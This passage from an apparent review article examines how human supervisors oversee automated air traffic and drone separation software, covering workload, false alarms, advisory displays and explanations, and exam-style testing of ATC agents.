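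When pilots faced two encounters at once, their overall workload was at its lowest, but their situational awareness fell. Perhaps they concentrated on the two encounters and stopped checking everything else, which would be less work. A company that monitored only workload would have seen no sign of a problem when its supervisors knew least about their traffic.

The ASSURE results suggest that fleet size can be almost irrelevant when each aircraft rarely needs a person. They don't show that one person could supervise 24 air taxis, because Wing's drones fly short, standardised trips and the pilot seldom has to talk to a controller. Wing also took part in the research and has an interest in high aircraft-to-pilot ratios, though the methods included eye tracking and other objective measures that are hard to influence.

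In all these experiments, the supervisor's own company controlled the aircraft that needed attention. Over a city, many of the other aircraft will belong to competitors. NASA Langley's *Uncrewed Aerial System Traffic Management Beyond Visual Line of Sight* describes a simulation of this situation, with seven vehicles flown from more than one control room. The operators share an area and coordinate through a UTM service supplier in normal and abnormal operations. Such a simulation could test what happens when two supervisors see the same conflict and each expects the other to move their aircraft, a problem that a single control room can't create.

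### Why no single ratio exists

The industry wants to know how many aircraft one person can supervise, because the cost of supervision depends on it. In July 2026 Wisk announced that one supervisor had overseen three of its air taxis, alongside ordinary traffic, in a simulation with NASA. The company believes this is a breakthrough, according to Daleo (2026) in *NASA, Boeing’s Wisk Aero Make Self-Flying Aircraft Breakthrough*. The taxis followed fixed instrument routes between two airfields in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the supervisor spoke to controllers who used existing procedures. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* lists response times, task delays, awareness and workload among the measures, but gives no results. Until results appear, the simulation shows that the arrangement can run, but not how safe it is or whether one supervisor could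 handle a fourth taxi.

Earlier studies also differ on how many aircraft one person can supervise. Chancey and Politowicz list experiments and estimates of two, four, five and eight aircraft per person, and one commercial case with 24 delivery drones. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the people were doing different jobs. A Reaper pilot had to steer, time each loiter and consult a controller, while a fleet manager chose a departure time and waited for a message.

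At least four things determine how many aircraft one person can handle:

- How often each aircraft needs a person, which depends on the traffic, the weather and the quality of the software.
- How long each intervention takes, including any conversation with a controller.
- How long an aircraft can wait. A drone that has finished circling a site can wait for minutes, but one on a collision course can't.
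- How often several aircraft need help together, and whether an alert directs the supervisor to each of them.

The number of aircraft affects safety mainly through these factors, and can do so in opposite directions. Suppose one supervisor has 24 aircraft that each need help once in ten hours, and another has three that each need help every 20 minutes. On an ordinary day, the supervisor with 24 has less to do, intervening 2.4 times an hour compared with nine. Then a storm closes the landing sites and every aircraft needs a new instruction. At the pace of the Reaper pilots, about 17 seconds for the first aircraft and 13 for each one after it, the supervisor with three finishes in 43 seconds and the one with 24 needs more than five minutes. Limiting the larger operation to three aircraft per person would therefore be unnecessarily strict on most days, but allowing 24 would leave it dangerously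 short of people in the storm.

Commercial UAV News reports that the researchers' own working group, formerly the m:N Working Group, also no longer concentrates solely on the ratio. The group is now called Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations. Samantha Emerson of Aptima (2026) says the true limit also depends on how dense and active the surrounding traffic is, how large an area the operator watches, and what role the operator has.

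One of its subgroups is developing simulations that an operator could run thousands of times before applying for FAA approval, to see how the need for human intervention affects safety. This is a better basis for approval than a fixed ratio, as long as the simulated supervisor behaves like a real one. A model that assumed a 12-second response to every conflict, as for a pilot with only one problem, would miss the 30-second delays. The model would also need a response time for failures that trigger no alert, which none of these experiments measured.

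## Experiments on missed alerts, false alarms and unexpected advice

The Reaper pilots acted quickly when an alarm sounded and slowly when they had to remember a task themselves. Better software may widen this gap. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Mica Endsley argues that as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, the people overseeing it lose situational awareness and become less likely to be able to take over when needed. She calls this the automation conundrum. Her 1999 study with David Kaber found that people recover slowly after heavy automation fails.

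Better software can still be much safer overall, even if its supervisor becomes less attentive. Suppose a tool fails ten times a year and its supervisor prevents an accident in half of those cases, which leaves five accidents. A better tool fails once a year, but its less attentive supervisor would prevent an accident only a quarter of the time, which leaves 0.75 accidents a year. Combining the new failure rate with the supervisor's earlier success rate would give 0.5 accidents a year, which is a third too low.

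Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, gives several reasons why awareness falls. People check automation less often once they trust it, and watching is more passive than doing the work. They may also get less information than before, sometimes because designers deliberately removed it from the display.

Slides published by the National Academies summarise a meta-analysis of earlier experiments by Onnasch, Wickens, Manzey and Li. People lost awareness as automation took over more of the work, even while the automation was working well. They looked less at the process it was handling, so they didn't notice when it failed.

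The conundrum concerns both how much work the automation does and how often it is right. On reliability, Sato and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment with a simple flight simulator, in which people became complacent when the automation was consistently reliable. They also cite a 2007 study in which people did badly the first time the automation failed and better on later failures. If that holds for separation software, supervisors will perform worst at the first serious failure, which may be the only one they ever see.

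Other results are less negative. In Endsley and Kaber's 1999 study, people understood the situation better when they and the automation made decisions jointly. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that models built on artificial laboratory tasks describe how people operate complex real systems, and they point to a frustrating gap between the models' predictions and practice.

A direct test of the conundrum would compare, for example, a tool that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 99.9% of the time. This is hard to do in a laboratory because the better tool fails so rarely. If a participant sees 20 conflicts an hour, the first tool fails about twice an hour and the second about once every 50 hours. Researchers can instead make the tool fail far more often than a real one would, or plant a failure and compare people who have the tool with people who don't. Both methods are useful, but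 neither compares two highly reliable tools.

### When the aid gets a conflict wrong

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports two experiments with experienced, fully qualified controllers. The simulated traffic followed Free Flight, a concept in which pilots share decisions that controllers normally make. In the first experiment, an aid that detected conflicts worked reliably, and the controllers performed better and had less workload than without it. In the second, the aid was imperfect, and the controllers were worse at detecting one particular conflict than they were without an aid.

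The comparison with manual work shows that controllers were capable of finding the conflict and that having the aid made them less likely to do so. The conundrum predicts that a more reliable aid would have made them even less likely to find it, but the experiment doesn't show this.

The same effect is likely over a city, because the participants were professionals and their task was to notice a conflict, which has to come before any manoeuvre. But the manual comparison would be less encouraging there, because forty air taxis on crossing routes form up to 780 pairs, too many for anyone to check by eye. A supervisor who distrusts the tool may have no better way to find what it missed.

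### False alarms and misses have different effects

A laboratory experiment at Old Dominion University, which works with NASA's Langley Research Center, distinguished false alarms from misses. Yamani presented the results in 2025 in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust in Highly Automated AAM*. AAM stands for advanced air mobility, which includes air taxis and delivery drones. Participants did a planning task with an automated aid that was right either always or 70% of the time. The 70% aid's errors were mostly false alarms, mostly misses, or an even mix of the two.

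The researchers measured trust with two questionnaires. They measured compliance by how often participants agreed with the aid when it gave an alert, and reliance by how often they agreed when it was silent.

Trust was lower with the 70% aids than with the perfect one, whatever their mix of errors, and it grew during the experiment only with the perfect aid. Behaviour depended on the type of error more than trust did. Compliance fell more with false alarms, and reliance fell more with misses. This agrees with a 2017 study by Chancey and colleagues.

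Both reactions can be reasonable. If an aid often misses problems, it makes sense for a supervisor to look for them when it gives no alert. But this takes attention, and a supervisor responsible for several aircraft has little to spare.

Yamani also reports that trust mediated the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance. Errors seem to have reduced trust, which made people less willing to act on alerts, but changes in trust did not explain why they stopped relying on silence. If the same is true of supervisors, a company that surveys their trust in a tool could learn something about how they will respond to alerts but much less about whether they still check the traffic when there are none.

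The main weakness is the error rate of around 30%, which Yamani calls unrealistically high. No regulator would accept separation software that was wrong so often. The team's next experiment uses highly reliable automation in MPATH, Langley's control software. Participants monitor aircraft while entering data, and a detection response task measures their spare attention by timing their reactions to a repeated signal. The experiment tests whether workload and readiness to intervene change when the automation hardly ever fails, which is much closer to Endsley's question. Yamani announced it without reporting results.

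### Why most alerts can be false

Even a very accurate tool can give mostly false alarms if real conflicts are rare. Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 is a real conflict, and that the tool detects 99% of real conflicts and gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless encounters. The table shows what happens in 100,000 encounters.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | 99 | 1 | 100 |
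| Harmless encounter | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts are real, or about 9%. In general, if p is the share of encounters that are real conflicts, d the share of those that the tool detects and f its false alarm rate,

share of alerts that are real = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Better detection hardly raises the share of alerts that are real conflicts. If the tool caught every conflict, the share would still be about 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises it to about 50%.

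Effective strategic deconfliction makes traffic safer but gives the supervisor even more reason to doubt each alert. If it removed nine in ten of the real conflicts and left the number of encounters unchanged, only about 1% of alerts would be real.

A supervisor whose aircraft have 500 encounters per shift would get five or six alerts per shift, but only about one real alert every two shifts. The tool would miss a conflict once in 200 shifts, or roughly once a year. The supervisor would therefore learn from experience to doubt alerts and to assume that there is no conflict when there is no alert. Both habits are right on average, but they are dangerous when an alert is real or the tool misses a conflict.

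A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for an alert, but the tool will then miss more conflicts or give less warning. An airliner conflict ten minutes away leaves time to wait for a better prediction. Two air taxis approaching head-on may have only 30 seconds in total, so developers of urban tools will find it harder to trade warning time for accuracy.

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied less with traffic alerts when more of the alerts were false, but they did better on another task they were doing at the same time. A supervisor who ignores alerts may likewise seem more productive until one of the alerts is real.

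### What controllers do with real alerts

False and unnecessary alerts are common in records from working control rooms. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that nuisance alerts made up 62% of conflict alerts in en-route centres, which handle traffic between airports, and 44% in terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports. They based these estimates on how long alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded. This method could count a real alert as a nuisance if a controller wrongly ignored it.

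*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* similarly found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. This low response rate doesn't show that false alarms had taught controllers to ignore real ones.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for this "cry-wolf" effect in radar data on 497 conflict alerts, about 47% of which were false. They found no evidence that false alerts made controllers complacent. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not respond to true alerts more slowly or less often, and those facilities did not have more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert.

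This is the best evidence against the simple view that false alarms make people ignore later alerts, because it comes from professionals handling real aircraft. But the reason for the good result may not apply to urban supervisors. En-route controllers were separating the traffic themselves, so they often already knew about a conflict and the alert was a backup. When a learned policy does the separating, the alert may be the supervisor's first sign of trouble, and a supervisor who doubts it must work out the situation from scratch.

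Yamani's caveat that a 30% error rate is unrealistic holds for the share of all the tool's judgments, but supervisors experience false alarms as a share of alerts, and that share can be far above 30%. In the control-room example with 100,000 encounters, the tool is wrong 1% of the time and 91% of its alerts are false. The finding that false alarms reduce compliance is therefore likely to matter for good tools too. The finding on misses is harder to apply, because a supervisor whose tool misses one conflict a year will probably keep relying on it, and the experiment with the 70% aid did not create that situation.

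### Software that separates twice the traffic

NASA's Ames Research Center tested an arrangement in which software separated aircraft and controllers managed by exception. The software was rule-based and the aircraft were conventional, but the division of labour is close to what planners intend for urban air traffic.

The first simulation, in August 2007, compared manual, interactive and fully automated conflict resolution at normal, double and triple traffic. The participants were four recently retired controllers and five students with knowledge of aviation (Homola, 2008). Automation improved safety and efficiency, especially in heavy traffic, and reduced workload. Because five of the nine participants were students, the manual results may understate what professionals could do.

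In a second simulation in 2008, at double and triple traffic, the software resolved 98% of the conflicts it handled strategically, well before a loss of separation. Across the simulation, controllers and software resolved only 75% of the conflicts that arose at short notice. *Human/automation response strategies in tactical conflict situations* (Homola, Mercer and colleagues, 2009) describes how controllers dealt with these short-notice conflicts with and without help from automated avoidance software.

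The third, in 2010, had six FAA managers who were still current on radar and four recently retired controllers. *A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2010) describes software that looked for conflicts 12 minutes ahead, worked out a new route and sent it to the aircraft without asking the controller. If the software detected a conflict with less than three minutes left, it calculated an emergency turn and sent it once less than two minutes remained. The controller then had to put the aircraft safely back on its route.

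The software could not send a turn of more than 31 degrees or a height change of more than 2,200 feet (670 metres) by itself. It passed conflicts that needed larger manoeuvres to the controller, who found a solution or ran the algorithm again. This rule makes it clear when a person should step in, but it also means that the controller gets the conflicts that need the largest manoeuvres without having worked on the easier ones.

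The display had also changed. With nearly 50 aircraft in a sector, full labels would have overlapped, so each aircraft appeared as a small arrowhead with its altitude, and controllers opened the full label only when they needed it. This is a sensible way to handle clutter, but it also gives controllers less information, which Endsley lists among the causes of lost awareness.

In half-hour runs at about 1.5 and 2 times normal traffic, workload was manageable in most situations and more than 99% of conflicts were resolved. Losses of separation still occurred, and Homola and colleagues linked them to the complexity of particular sectors. Participants thought they had kept reasonable situational awareness. They found the arrangement highly acceptable at the lower traffic level and less acceptable at the higher one.

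If conflicts grow with the square of the traffic, doubling the traffic quadruples the number left unresolved, even at a constant resolution rate above 99%.

The 2010 study also included three-hour runs with bad weather and arrival schedules, much longer than any session in the Dallas or Los Angeles studies. *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, 2011) describes fifteen active and recently retired controllers and supervisors working over four afternoons. When heavy scheduling coincided with growing storms, more aircraft flew into storm cells. This shows that separation software can work well at keeping aircraft apart while they fly into dangerous weather. Prevot reports later improvements to the tools and procedures and concludes that, with more refinement, such operations could routinely achieve what was then impossible.

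These simulations are good evidence that controllers can work alongside automated separation at high density, but weaker evidence about whether they can take over from it. Participants dealt with individual conflicts that the software passed to them while it continued to separate all the other aircraft. Nobody had to take over all the traffic at twice the normal level after the software stopped. If they had failed at that, the reason might have been the number of aircraft rather than poor awareness.

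The time available differs even more. NASA's software sent its emergency turn with up to two minutes left before loss of separation, while the two head-on air taxis had only 30 seconds from detection. By NASA's standard, many urban conflicts would be emergencies from the moment they appeared. The 75% result for conflicts at short notice is probably more relevant to cities than the 98% and 99% results, although the traffic was too different to use it as an estimate.

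### Advice that differs from the controller's own plan

A tool can also give safe advice that its user dislikes. The European project MAHALO tested whether controllers respond better to machine-learned advice that matches their own style, and whether explanations help. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* sets out the possibilities in a grid. Software is "Stupid AI" if it does something strange for no apparent reason, "Peculiar AI" if it does something strange but understandable, and "Confusing AI" if it does the right thing but nobody can tell why.

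An earlier project called MUFASA gave some reason to expect personalized advice to work. Researchers disguised recordings of sixteen controllers' own solutions and presented them as advice from software. The controllers accepted this advice more often than other advice, and responded to it faster.

In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe MAHALO's main experiment, with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. These were six situations, each shown six times and rotated to make them hard to recognise. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised software that did routine tasks and recommended a change of heading when two aircraft were in conflict. They could accept the advice, change it slightly or replace it with a different manoeuvre. Only the Swedish group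 could reject it outright.

The advice came in three versions. Personal advice matched the individual controller's habits, group advice matched those of the participants as a whole, and optimised advice was designed to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes, without regard to anyone's habits. The display had three levels of explanation. The first showed only the recommended heading, the second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the third added text that included the distance at which the two aircraft would pass.

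The results were mixed. The table shows how much, on average, controllers changed the advised passing distance for the same conflict in both countries.

| Simulation | Personal advice | Group advice | Optimised advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3.0 km | 2.8 km | 1.0 km |
| Sweden | 1.3 km | 2.7 km | 3.7 km |

Italian controllers changed the optimised advice least. Swedish controllers changed it most, although the differences between individual pairs of versions were not statistically significant for the Swedish group. In this conflict, the Swedish controllers still agreed more with the optimised advice than with the group advice. In the second conflict, they agreed more with both the personal and group advice than with the optimised advice.

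Westin and colleagues think the passing distance explains the result. The Italian version of the optimised advice aimed for about 12 to 14 kilometres and came early, while the Swedish version aimed for more than 19 kilometres and came later than most controllers would have acted. Controllers liked the optimised advice better when its safety margin was close to their own.

Most controllers did not solve the same conflict in the same way each time, and 36 solutions were too few to train a reliable model of one person. The researchers therefore constructed the personalised advice from patterns they found in each controller's solutions. The experiment tests personalised advice, but it doesn't show that a machine can learn to give it.

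### Explanations can reduce agreement

MAHALO found no significant overall benefit from explanations, and the trend was in the opposite direction. Once controllers could see the passing distance, they could compare it with the one they preferred. Controllers who preferred a similar distance responded to the optimised advice as well as before or better, while those who preferred a different distance generally liked the advice less and changed it more.

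This pattern is plausible but not firmly established. Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four combinations of country and conflict gave 84 possible comparisons between the two groups of controllers. Eleven were significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about four expected by chance. Ten of the eleven favoured the group whose preferences were closer to the advice, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

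Westin and colleagues sensibly conclude that an explanation should help people decide whether advice suits the situation, even if they then reject it. A developer who judges explanations by how often supervisors accept the advice could choose the most persuasive explanation over the most informative one.

The experiment didn't establish whether explanations help people catch bad advice. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's summary of the MAHALO project, discusses software that works poorly, but only as a thought experiment. It also warns that advice can add to the work of controllers, who have to process the recommendation and compare it with their own plan. Advice can also steer people towards one kind of solution. MAHALO's software always moved a single aircraft, although some controllers preferred to turn both slightly.

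The controllers' dislike of unfamiliar advice is likely to carry over to cities, since they were professionals responding to partly machine-learned software. The explanations are harder to transfer. MAHALO's optimised advice came from a learning algorithm that adjusted a hand-written avoidance method, so the software had an explicit passing distance to display. The policies tested over Frisco choose only the next speed change and have no target passing distance. Software could estimate the distance by simulating the next half-minute, but the estimate would depend on what the other drones' policies did.

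An urban supervisor would also be under more time pressure than the controllers in MAHALO. Each MAHALO run contained one conflict, and the simulation paused after the controller responded so that the controller could rate the advice. An urban supervisor would have to read an explanation while several other aircraft kept moving. If the explanation takes ten seconds to read and the aircraft must turn within 17 seconds, the supervisor has seven seconds left to reject the advice, find a better manoeuvre and send it.

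## Prototypes and fieldwork on how to keep the human useful

If a supervisor has only seven seconds to reject a manoeuvre and find a better one, designers can try to help the supervisor use that time better or assign the supervisor a different job. There is good reason to keep a person involved. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, cites research on major incidents in which pilots averted possible catastrophes. Equipment malfunctions posed a threat in 55% of the incidents, and in more than 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. A supervisor on the ground has less information than a pilot in the cockpit, but software is also likely to struggle with unforeseen faults.

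### Calling a person only for exceptions

Management by exception, in which the software alerts a person only when something abnormal happens, saves the person's attention because most aircraft never need it. The designer has to define what counts as an exception, choose who is alerted and decide what the aircraft does until that person responds.

Defining an exception is easiest when the software can detect its own failure. A route planner can report that it found no route, and NASA's 2010 software handed over any conflict that needed too large a manoeuvre. A learned policy like those tested over Frisco gives no such signal, so a separate program has to detect when the policy is failing. If the policy met 200 conflicts an hour and failed to solve four, a program that detected three of those failures would send the supervisor three alerts. The fourth failure would produce no alert, just like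 the 196 conflicts that the policy solved.

GOF2.0, a European demonstration project on urban airspace, supports this design for air traffic controllers. Its list of outcomes calls for controllers to interact directly with U-space, the European counterpart of UTM, only on a "must-know, exception basis". Someone else would then have to watch the drones the rest of the time. *Investigating Transparency Needs for Supervising Unmanned Air Traffic Management Systems* (Zou and Borst, 2023) cites earlier research suggesting that controllers should perhaps not take on this task on top of their regular work. Zou and Borst think it may require a dedicated supervisor, such as a drone pilot or engineer.

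The best evidence for this design still comes from NASA's simulations with conventional traffic. The design's main weakness is that people can miss the call, as some fleet managers did when they overlooked messages on their workstation.

Neogi and colleagues describe another problem, a mismatch that arises when one party has the authority to act and another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible party then has the extra work of monitoring the other. A supervisor who must answer for every manoeuvre has good reason to watch them all, so the design may save less attention than intended.

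Neogi and colleagues also correct a common misreading of the Fitts report, an often-cited comparison of human and machine abilities. The report described people as poor *passive* monitors, not poor monitors in general. A supervisor who has something to do between exceptions, such as comparing reported positions with radar, may therefore stay more alert than one who only waits for a message.

### HAIKU's assistant for an urban coordinator

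The European project HAIKU developed AI assistants for six kinds of aviation work. It ran from September 2022 to August 2025, according to its entry in TRIMIS, the European Commission's database of transport research. One assistant is for an urban air mobility coordinator, who manages drone and air-taxi traffic over a city.

According to Linköping University's *HAIKU* page, this assistant helps the coordinator with repetitive tasks, traffic monitoring and non-standard situations, both in planning and during flights. The university led the work with support from LFV, the Swedish air navigation provider. The work built on an earlier project, described in the university's *UTM CITY*, on handling heavy urban traffic with a high level of automation and a human in the loop.

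*A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) gives the software a larger role, as an "executive AI 'manager'" of drones and air taxis without pilots. In the paper's summary of the European regulator's categories, an executive agent runs the operation while a human oversees it and can intervene. In less autonomous categories, the software supports the human or carries out tasks on request. In the most autonomous category, the human can't intervene.

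These two descriptions imply different jobs for the coordinator. Suppose a landing pad closes while six taxis are flying to it. An assistant would list the taxis and perhaps suggest other pads, and the coordinator would choose. An executive manager would divert all six, and the coordinator would have to spot and correct any bad diversion. Neither source specifies whether the coordinator would make the correction by cancelling a single diversion, changing a rule for all of them or taking over the taxis.

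*Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* describes software that carries out some of a controller's tasks by itself and takes the controller's workload into account when it reports on them. Its developers built part of it in the UTM CITY simulator. Such an assistant could spare a busy coordinator many interruptions. But coordinators are busiest when plans are failing, which is a bad time for the software to hold back the wrong messages.

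HAIKU's developers had held a first round of validation for all six assistants by February 2024, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. Four of the six had simple prototypes by then, but the urban assistant did not, and the summary gives no results for it. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* lists a report on a second round. Neither summary shows how quickly coordinators noticed a problem or how well they corrected it, so the urban assistant remains a proposal with little public evidence behind it.

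The project's review method produced more concrete findings for a different assistant, which gives tower controllers the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. In each review, a designer, a controller, an AI developer and a human factors specialist work through up to 160 questions about the design. They also chart what the person and the software do at each step, and ask what would happen if a step went wrong.

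In the first trials of the runway tool, some participants missed the arrows that signalled a change in the order. The review also showed that a broken connection could leave an outdated order on the screen, and that a controller starting a shift during a change would need a briefing. An urban coordinator could face all three problems. Kirwan and colleagues say each analysis typically takes one to five days, so it can find design faults quickly, before a full experiment. It can't measure how often those faults would lead to a loss of separation.

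### Showing the room for manoeuvre

A display that recommends a single heading gives the supervisor little to check. If it also shows which other headings are safe, the supervisor can see how much margin the advice leaves and choose an alternative.

For example, suppose two air taxis are flying head-on at 75 metres per second each, with a minimum separation of 500 metres. When they are 5 kilometres apart, one of them must turn at least 11.5 degrees left or right to pass safely, assuming it turns instantly and the other flies straight on. The display would shade a wedge 23 degrees wide around the taxi's current heading. Fifteen seconds later, the taxis are 2,750 metres apart and the wedge has grown to 42 degrees. A supervisor can see that safe headings are running out, which a single arrow wouldn't show.

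The same idea works for batteries. A battery icon tells the supervisor how much charge a drone has left, but not where it can still go. Zou and Borst (2026), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, describe a display that draws the reachable area on the map as an ellipse. A drone can detour through a point and still reach its destination if

distance to the point + distance from the point to the destination ≤ remaining range

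With 6 kilometres of range and 4 kilometres to go, the drone can detour up to 2.2 kilometres to one side at the halfway point if there is no wind. The supervisor can see at a glance whether the drone can get around a closed area.

Zou and Borst report many promising results for displays of this kind in aviation. MAHALO's controllers, however, gained no significant overall benefit from the diagram of safe and unsafe headings they had in some runs. These displays also have limits that matter over a city. Each shows the options of one aircraft, so someone handling five has to choose which to look at. The shaded area also depends on accurate position data, so navigation errors could make dangerous headings look safe.

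A diagram of headings would also mislead anyone supervising the Frisco policies, which can't make a drone turn. Their supervisor would instead need a strip showing safe and unsafe speeds. If the whole strip is marked unsafe, no speed change by that drone will solve the conflict, and the supervisor would know that waiting for the policy's next decision won't help unless the other drone gives way.

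### Explanations and the time they take

Explanations are meant to help a supervisor who can see what the software chose but not why. Zou and Borst sort the information that software could disclose into seven categories. The table shows how each category applies to a planner that reroutes a drone around a crewed aircraft near an airport.

| Category | What the supervisor would see |
|---|---|
| Solution | The old and new routes, with planned turns |
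| Purpose | The planner's goal, such as the quickest route without a conflict |
| Expected outcomes | Where and when the aircraft will be closest, and how close, on each route |
| Constraints | Required separation, battery range, permitted area and wind |
| Explored solutions | Other routes that the planner considered |
| Cost values | The score of each route |
| Computational process | An animation of the search |

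Zou and Borst call the first three categories operational transparency, because they describe the situation, and the last three engineering transparency, which concerns how the software works. The constraints belong to both.

For the 2023 paper, they asked 12 controllers and 12 drone operators and engineers to rate 20 such pieces of information in three scenarios: a single drone, a planner that could not find a route, and several drones. Participants considered all 20 valuable in general but typically preferred operational information. The 2026 article, which extends this work, reports that participants found transparency especially important when the automation failed.

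The survey found no significant difference between controllers and drone operators, and Zou and Borst suggest that one design might suit both. With 12 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also measured preferences, not performance. A supervisor with a conflict on the screen may not open an explanation that they would have time to appreciate while filling in a questionnaire.

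Controllers have raised this objection themselves. Zou and Borst summarise a study from the European project ARTIMATION in which controllers tried three displays. One showed only the proposed solution, one added a heat map of the paths the algorithm had explored, and one previewed the solution step by step and explained the alternatives. The controllers preferred the display with only the solution because they were short of time. Their conflicts involved conventional aircraft, so the objection is likely to be even stronger for air taxis with half a minute to resolve a conflict.

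The usual reply is that explanations are useful at other times. ARTIMATION's controllers thought explanations would help during initial training. In live work, they wanted them hidden by default but available on request. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025) examined 11 operational goals and found a clear need for explanations when controllers document a decision or write a report. Controllers were less likely to want an explanation when the advice matched their own approach. These findings are presented as preliminary and draw on existing research rather than a new experiment.

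This reply works well for planning, where two companies may have an hour to settle a conflict between flight plans. It also works for reviewing incidents, if something selects the cases to review. Twenty drones over Frisco make 24,000 decisions an hour, so nobody could read an explanation of each.

An explanation does little for a supervisor in the middle of a conflict. If controllers mainly want explanations when the advice differs from their own plan, they need to have a plan. Someone supervising software that separates all the traffic may not have one, and so can't tell whether the advice is surprising. Knowing where the software tends to go wrong does help at that moment, and supervisors can learn this beforehand, perhaps from explanations in training.

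### Setting limits instead of solving conflicts

Better displays and explanations still leave the supervisor dealing with one conflict at a time. An alternative is to let the software handle conflicts while the supervisor sets its limits, such as how many flights may enter an area, which areas they must avoid and how far apart they must stay. These decisions take effect over minutes, so the supervisor has enough time to make them.

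In simulations by Chen and colleagues, lowering the traffic cap from nine flights per 200 seconds to seven cut the estimated collision rate under their learned policy by about 97%. A supervisor who picked out individual conflicts could not expect to achieve a similar reduction. The lower cap also reduced traffic through the bottleneck from 162 flights an hour to 126.

The supervisor would need to know when to lower the cap. The average gap between flights differs by only about six seconds under the two caps, which is hard to see on a map, but near-collisions would happen much more often under the higher one. If we undo the conversion that Chen and colleagues used to estimate collisions, ten taxis would have a near-collision about every 20 minutes under the lower cap and more than one a minute under the higher cap. A simple counter could therefore warn the supervisor within a few minutes,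 though a collision avoidance system would have to handle the near-collisions in the meantime.

Limits act slowly on traffic already in the air. If flights last 15 minutes, it can take that long for every taxi admitted under the old cap to land. Larger spacing has the same problem. Suppose a supervisor increases the gap between taxis from 45 seconds to 60, which reduces landings from 80 an hour to 60. The second taxi in an existing stream has to lose 15 seconds, the third 30 seconds and the tenth 135 seconds. If the tenth taxi slowed from 75 to 60 metres per second, it would need 40 kilometres to lose that much time. The new spacing therefore has to start with taxis still on the ground.

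Closing an area takes effect sooner, but it can leave the planner unable to find a feasible route for some aircraft, as in Zou and Borst's failure scenario. This could easily happen if a supervisor closed an area that a drone with a low battery had to cross. The supervisor would then have to reopen part of the area or land the drone elsewhere. Showing the supervisor beforehand which flights a closure would strand would prevent some of these cases.

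Supervision by limits also needs someone with authority over the whole network. A fleet manager can cap only one company's flights, and a competitor might add flights in their place. HAIKU's urban coordinator might be better placed, but every operator would press for a high cap. Researchers have tested this kind of supervision less than the others. The vertiport managers in Virginia used it when they closed landing pads, but they were mostly reacting to disruptions. The experiment that Suzuki and colleagues plan does not let the manager change the spacing.

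### An examination for separation software

A supervisor could also leave more to software that had already proved its competence. Project Bluebird is a British partnership between the air traffic control provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project examined two AI agents using a test adapted from NATS's examination for trainee controllers. The agents controlled simulated en-route traffic, and the humans in the loop were their examiners.

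The trainees' course lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. It covers six competencies. After 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the researchers kept four for the agents (safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors) and left out communication and human factors. Developers could use the training exercises freely, but the researchers hid the examination exercises from them, as NATS does with its trainees.

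Each agent completed three half-hour exam exercises. An instructor watched, wrote a report and graded every competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then considered the reports as a whole and declared each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, so the assessor may overlook an isolated slip but is likely to fail a candidate with a pattern of errors.

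To check whether instructors agree with one another, the researchers also had at least seven of them independently grade each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on Kendall's W, a scale on which 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. This is far better than chance, but a borderline candidate's result could still depend on which instructor graded the run. The instructors agreed about the agents as much as they did about the trainees.

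Hawk follows rules that its developers derived from training materials, instructors' comments and interviews with experts. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm that adjusts each aircraft's planned route and heights until it finds a safe and efficient combination. Neither agent is a learned policy. Falcon took the examination once and Hawk twice. The table shows whether the assessor found each competency satisfactory.

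| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hawk improved after its developers revised it in response to the assessor's comments, for example by making it identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. The paper describes only one set of three examination exercises, so some of the improvement may have come from correcting weaknesses that showed up in those exercises.

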